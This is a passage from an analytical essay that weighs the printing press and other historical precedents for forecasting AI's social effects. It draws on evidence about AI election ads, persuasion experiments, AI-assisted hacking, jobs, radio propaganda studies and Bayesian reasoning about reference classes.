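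Campaigns also spent far more on AI advertising than in the 2024 cycle. Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) had identified 164 political advertisements made or enhanced with AI by early September. By October the project had counted 220, worth over $137 million, compared with $50,000 in 2024, according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026).

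The Republicans then lost heavily, and Talarico, one of the candidates most targeted by AI fakes, won his race. In *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, Javaid (2026) takes the results as a sign that the advertisements failed. They may have, but the results alone can't show it, because the Republicans might have lost by more without the advertisements. The results do count against the fear that large numbers of AI fakes would be enough to win an election.

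### Have conversations with AI divided people?

The few experiments on division suggest that AI can reduce it, contrary to the story about print. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, researchers told an AI to strengthen or weaken participants' views on issues such as housing and immigration. Conversations with the AI made people less confident in their views for up to 21 days, but the researchers found no sign that it could make them more confident. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes an experiment in which people felt less hostile to the other side when they believed an opposing message came from AI.

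This evidence is encouraging but thin. The researchers chose which arguments people saw, whereas people outside an experiment can choose a chatbot that agrees with them. People at the political extremes are the most likely to use chatbots for news, with 16% of those on the far left and 15% on the far right doing so. A person who is less sure about housing policy may still vote for the same party and dislike the other one just as much.

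### Break-ins, jobs and theorems

A forecaster relying on the story of print would have had no reason to look for a rise in hacking. On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The attackers combined automated tools with either cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. The centre said that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. Investigators often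 can't tell whether an attacker used AI, so AI's share of the increase is uncertain.

The effect on jobs is also hard to measure. The investment bank Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month, whereas employers ordinarily lay off more than a million people a month. Companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, and the count leaves out people firms would have hired if not for AI. Goldman also estimates that construction work tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend, but those jobs mostly go to people other than those laid off and may disappear when construction ends.

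In research, AI's help with writing is easier to count than its help with discovery. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026) estimates that 89% of papers in a large biomedical archive at the end of 2025 were written with LLM help. A scientist could have used AI only to polish the English, so this doesn't show how much of the science AI did. AI's contribution to discovery is clearest in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a December 2026 analysis on LessWrong, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results, which is more than mathematicians had resolved from 1992 to 2025.

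### Four years of evidence

All this evidence comes from the first four years after ChatGPT's release. About half of American adults now use chatbots, and 24% use them daily, according to Bestvater and colleagues. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 4% use them almost constantly. Only a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures cited in the same Fortune article. So effects that depend on most people using AI every day have hardly had time to appear.

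Experiments are the best way to show that AI caused a change, because researchers choose at random who is exposed to it. But like the comparisons of cities with and without a press, they would miss a change that affected both groups equally, such as a general loss of trust in written evidence. Results also go out of date. AI companies have released stronger models since Hackenburg and colleagues began their experiments in October 2025.

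Repeated surveys can detect a change that affects everyone, but they can't establish its cause. Records from deployed systems show what people do outside paid studies. In one week of September 2026, for example, only about 0.5% of American conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude were about elections or voting, according to figures that Velez and colleagues cite. But companies control these records, and the records don't show what users went on to believe or do.

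None of these methods can yet show what AI will do over decades, as children grow up with it and governments, schools and courts adapt. Kramer's handbook for witch-hunters may have taken two generations to have its full effect, so a survey of the courts in 1510 could easily have made it look harmless.

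## How far one historical case should move a forecast

Forecasters turn to historical precedents because there are so few years of data on AI. Those who accept the popular story about the printing press still have to decide how much a single case should change a forecast, and probability theory gives a fairly exact answer.

### Updating on the printing press

The numbers in this example are invented. A forecaster gives a 30% chance to the hypothesis that major information technologies raise the risk of large-scale violence. She then learns that a violent upheaval followed the arrival of print in Europe. If the hypothesis is true, she thinks such an upheaval was 90% likely. If it is false, she thinks it was 50% likely, because early modern Europe was often at war anyway.

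A forecaster who gives the hypothesis a 30% chance can imagine 100 equally likely worlds, with the hypothesis true in 30 of them. An upheaval follows print in 27 of those 30 worlds and in 35 of the other 70. She knows only that she lives in one of the 62 worlds with an upheaval. The hypothesis is true in 27 of those 62, so she should raise her probability from 30% to about 44%.

The likelihood ratio measures the strength of this evidence. Here it is 90 ÷ 50, or 1.8, and multiplying her original odds by it gives the new odds:

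(30 ÷ 70) × 1.8 = 0.77, or about 44%

The result depends heavily on the 50%, which is probably too low, because France and Spain were rarely at peace between 1618 and 1678. That 50% should also rise with the length of time the forecaster allows, and the popular story allows 168 years. If she changes the 50% to 80%, her belief rises only to 33%, and if she changes it to 90%, her belief stays the same.

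A 14-point rise in her belief in the hypothesis also raises her forecast of violence from AI by much less than 14 points. Suppose she gives a region a 10% chance of large-scale violence over the next twenty years if the hypothesis is false, and 15% if it is true. Her forecast then rises from 11.5% before she considered the printing press to 12.2% afterwards. If she thought AI could triple the risk to 30%, her forecast would rise from 16% to 18.7%. Both calculations assume that AI is similar enough to earlier information technologies for the hypothesis to apply to it.

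### Choosing a case because upheaval followed

The forecaster's update to 44% assumes that she would have considered the printing press regardless of what followed it. But people who write about AI and upheaval often choose the press because they already associate it with religious war.

Suppose someone searches six information technologies (print, the telegraph, cheap newspapers, radio, television and the internet) for one that came before an upheaval, and reports only that one. Suppose also that the same percentages apply to each technology and that the six are independent. If the hypothesis is true, the search is almost certain to succeed. If it is false, the search still succeeds 98% of the time, because the chance that none of the six came before an upheaval is 0.5⁶, or 1 in 64. The likelihood ratio is then 1.02, so a belief of 30% stays at about 30%.

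She would learn much more by counting all six cases. Her belief should rise to 94% if upheaval followed all six, and to 62% if it followed five. If it followed only four, her belief should fall to 15%, because two cases without upheaval would be unlikely if the hypothesis were true.

So one doubtful classification could move her belief between 15% and 62%, and several of the six cases are hard to classify. Public telegraph lines opened a few years before the revolutions of 1848, but those revolutions also followed bad harvests. Television spread through western Europe during an unusually long peace, but the protests of 1968 might count as upheaval. The cases also overlap, since the Second World War came after both cheap newspapers and radio.

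AI may not belong in the same reference class as the printing press. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives electricity and the internet as examples of transformative technologies that were still "normal". A forecaster who compares AI to electricity will think about factories and wages rather than the heresy and pamphlets that print brings to mind. No rule determines which reference class is right, so it is sensible to try several and, if the forecasts differ a lot, to acknowledge that much uncertainty.

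### Radio in Germany and Rwanda

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by comparing many places that had different amounts of the same technology. Such comparisons have had mixed results. Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, lists three studies that linked mobile phone coverage to more collective violence in Africa. Other studies linked phones to less violence in Myanmar and to fewer attacks on government and coalition troops in Iraq. One of the African studies also found less collective violence where more people owned radios. "Information technology" may be too broad a class to have a useful base rate.

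German radio had opposite effects within a few years. *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) compared areas with and without radio access. While the democratic government was broadcasting news that favoured its own side, Nazi support grew more slowly where people could listen. After Hitler became chancellor, the broadcasts turned pro-Nazi, and radio helped the Nazis in the last competitive election campaign. Local attitudes mattered too. According to Danning's summary of the study, antisemitic broadcasts increased denunciations of Jews where antisemitism had historically been strong, but reduced them where it had been weak.

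The best-known estimate of how much violence a medium caused comes from Rwanda. In 1993 Hutu hard-liners founded RTLM, a popular radio station that called for the extermination of the Tutsi minority during the 1994 genocide. Rwanda's hills blocked its signal in some places, more or less at random. In *Propaganda and Conflict*, Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) therefore compared the share of each village that could receive the station with the number of people the courts later prosecuted there. Where coverage was one standard deviation higher, 12–13% more people had taken part in the genocide. He attributed about 51,000 participants, or 10% of the total, to the station. Another station, which did not call for genocide, had no such effect.

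About 16,000 people joined the militias because of radio coverage in neighbouring villages, and about 6,000 because of coverage in their own. Yanagizawa-Drott thinks the station persuaded a limited number of local leaders, who then recruited others face to face. The message of Luther's pamphlets probably spread in a similar way, through preachers, to people who could not read.

Danning objects that receiving a signal at home is different from listening. Rwandans heard the radio in bars, in taxis and at work, and many farmed hillsides where reception was better than in the valleys. He also tested whether the radio data helped predict the violence. Given two villages picked at random, Yanagizawa-Drott's model correctly identified the one with more participants 64.4% of the time with the radio data and 64.5% of the time without it.

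This test weakens the causal claim less than it seems to. Even if the station caused a tenth of the violence, knowing which villages had a signal could add almost nothing to a prediction of where violence occurred, because villages differ in so many other ways. If people without a signal at home heard the station elsewhere, comparing villages could also easily understate its effect, just as comparing cities misses readers who bought pamphlets from out of town.

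Danning also cites evidence that is harder to answer. A study of the same data by commune, a larger unit than the village, found no significant link between radio coverage and killing. The political scientist Scott Straus interviewed 210 perpetrators and found that local people had mobilised most of them. He also noted that the most extreme broadcasts came after most of the killing. His article, *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2007), rejects the idea that RTLM was a primary cause of the genocide but finds that it had some effect under certain conditions.

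Danning thinks the station probably contributed to some killings. But his summary for the website of FIRE, a free-speech campaign group he worked for, has a more sweeping title, *Research casts more doubt on the assumption that ‘hate speech’ causes violence*. One disputed estimate from one country can't support a claim about hate speech in general.

It is reasonable to think RTLM made the genocide somewhat worse and to treat the 10% figure as very uncertain. Even if it is right, about 90% of participants would have taken part without the station. Rwanda is also a selected case. Straus writes in *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects* that it has become a "textbook case" of how radio speech can spark genocide. Few people write about the many countries where radio arrived and no genocide followed.

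### When competition takes away the choice

Using the base rate assumes that every society is equally exposed to a technology's effects. Allan Dafoe, now director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, has studied when a society can refuse those effects, as part of his work on technological determinism. He published his account in 2015, when he was an academic, and discussed it ten years later in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours.

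Dafoe began with a disagreement about method between scholars who study an invention closely and those who study centuries. The first group finds people arguing and choosing, and tends to conclude that people control technology. The second finds trends that nobody seems to have chosen. Dafoe compares the second group to someone who notices that the sea is highest when the Moon is overhead, while colleagues explain waves by wind and thrown stones. Those colleagues are right about what causes ripples, but they would be wrong to dismiss the Moon's effect on the tides.

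He attributes the long trends to military and economic competition, which he says "forces us through" the door that technology opens. A society can ignore a new technology as long as no rival gains much from it. Once a rival uses it to become richer or stronger, the others must adopt it too or lose resources to that rival.

Dafoe's main example is Japan. The Tokugawa shoguns brought gunmakers together and paid them not to make guns, and the country turned away from firearms for about 200 years. Dafoe overstates this when he says that Japan lost the technology, since some gunsmiths kept working. Japan could sustain this choice because the sea protected it, until an American fleet arrived in 1853 with steamships and heavy cannon to demand trade. Within about fifteen years the old regime had fallen, and the new government set out to learn Western industrial methods.

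Other research suggests that this mechanism also operates outside Japan. Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, argue that countries adopt technology faster when competition between states is stronger, because their leaders fear attack or coercion. This fear would also help explain why the Ottomans adopted guns so much sooner than printing, since an army without guns could lose its next battle, whereas the disadvantage of lacking printed books grew much more slowly.

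For AI, this suggests that armies and companies with strong rivals will have little choice about adopting it, while school systems and courts will have more. It does not imply that upheaval must follow, since competition can force everyone to adopt a machine without making them fight. Dafoe thinks the indirect effects of technology are very hard to foresee. He also says military competition has declined a lot in the modern era, which should leave countries more room to choose than Japan had in 1853.

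### Will institutions set the pace?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, use "technological determinism" differently, to mean the view that superintelligence will transform society by removing every obstacle. They expect AI to keep improving quickly but think its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. For example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years because of safety risks and regulation. Kapoor and colleagues don't treat this delay as permanent, and they ask whether drug testing can be made faster and call for serious reform of institutions.

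Many heads of AI companies, by contrast, expect a century's worth of progress within a few years, Kapoor and colleagues report. Some of the industry's strongest critics also expect very fast change and want to slow AI development because of it. Prospect contrasts Narayanan and Kapoor with one such forecaster, Daniel Kokotajlo, who thinks AI could bring extraordinary prosperity and health but that its goals may be unknowable and dangerous. He is a co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI speeds up its own development. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) explains why it is hard to find a middle ground between Narayanan and Kapoor's view and that scenario. If they are right, a forecaster shouldn't just average the two.

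Much of the disagreement is about whether AI could do the adapting itself. The slow spread of print or electricity would be a poor guide if AI systems could design the trials and reorganise the hospitals, but is more relevant if people have to do this work. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended tasks. In their first test of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers written by AI agents. That result could soon be out of date, and the researchers plan to repeat the test regularly with better models.

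Institutions also slow some uses of AI much more than others. Criminals can hack with AI agents without the regulatory approval that a new drug needs. The obstacles that Kapoor and colleagues describe may therefore delay many of AI's benefits longer than some of its harms. This makes it a poor forecast to say that institutions will set the pace of AI hacking. It also strengthens Kapoor and colleagues' case for better defences throughout society, which they call the most neglected part of managing AI risks.

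### Rules for using a precedent

A single case can show that something is possible. The Twelve Articles, for instance, show that cheap print can help join scattered revolts into a large one. A case can also suggest mechanisms to watch, such as competition between printers, and show that effects may take generations to appear.

It can't supply a probability, since one upheaval is compatible with almost any underlying risk. Nor can it supply a date, because the timing of the Reformation depended on more than the press. It can't even supply a direction, as the German radio study shows. A few habits help to keep a precedent within these limits:

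1. Choose the outcome first. A forecaster worried about how deadly a war would be should study how armies were fed and paid, which may have little to do with why the war began.
2. Set the deadline before looking at the history. Someone who allows AI twenty years to cause a war should not count the Thirty Years' War as a success for a theory about print.
3. Look for cases in which nothing happened. Italy had some of Europe's busiest presses and no lasting Reformation, so a forecaster who cites Germany should explain the difference.
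4. Ask who would have to cooperate. Luther needed a prince to protect him, and a witch-hunter needed a court. A company that wants to replace its lawyers with AI may need the consent of judges and regulators.
5. Give direct evidence more weight when it exists. A forecast about covert persuasion by chatbots should start from the eight-week experiment that moved opinion by 1 point, and only then consider pamphlets.

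### A forecast that could turn out wrong

The popular forecast says roughly that AI will break up the information order as the press did, and that long and violent conflict will follow. It gives no place, date or measure, so no event could count against it. The same idea can be turned into a conditional forecast about the 48 countries and territories in the survey that found record low trust in news:

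*If the share of people who use chatbots for news each week at least doubles from its 2026 level of 10% by 2030, then riots and violent protests per person will increase more in the 16 places where use grew most than in the 16 where it grew least, comparing 2031–35 with 2021–25.*

The forecast is about riots because wars are too rare to compare over five years in so few places. To settle the forecast, someone would need to choose one source of riot data now and compare the median of each group, so that a single country in crisis doesn't determine the result.

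If chatbots make no difference, the forecast has about a 50% chance of coming true, because either group could see the larger increase. Suppose the chance is 70% if major information technologies raise the risk of violence. A forecaster who thinks that hypothesis is 30% likely should then give the forecast a 56% chance. If the printing press case raises the forecaster's probability for the hypothesis to 44%, the forecast's chance should rise to 59%.

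A correct forecast would not prove that chatbots caused the riots. People may turn to chatbots for news in countries where they already distrust the government, much as printers chose cities that already differed from the rest. But if riots increased more where people hardly used chatbots, that would be some evidence against expecting a repeat of the Reformation.
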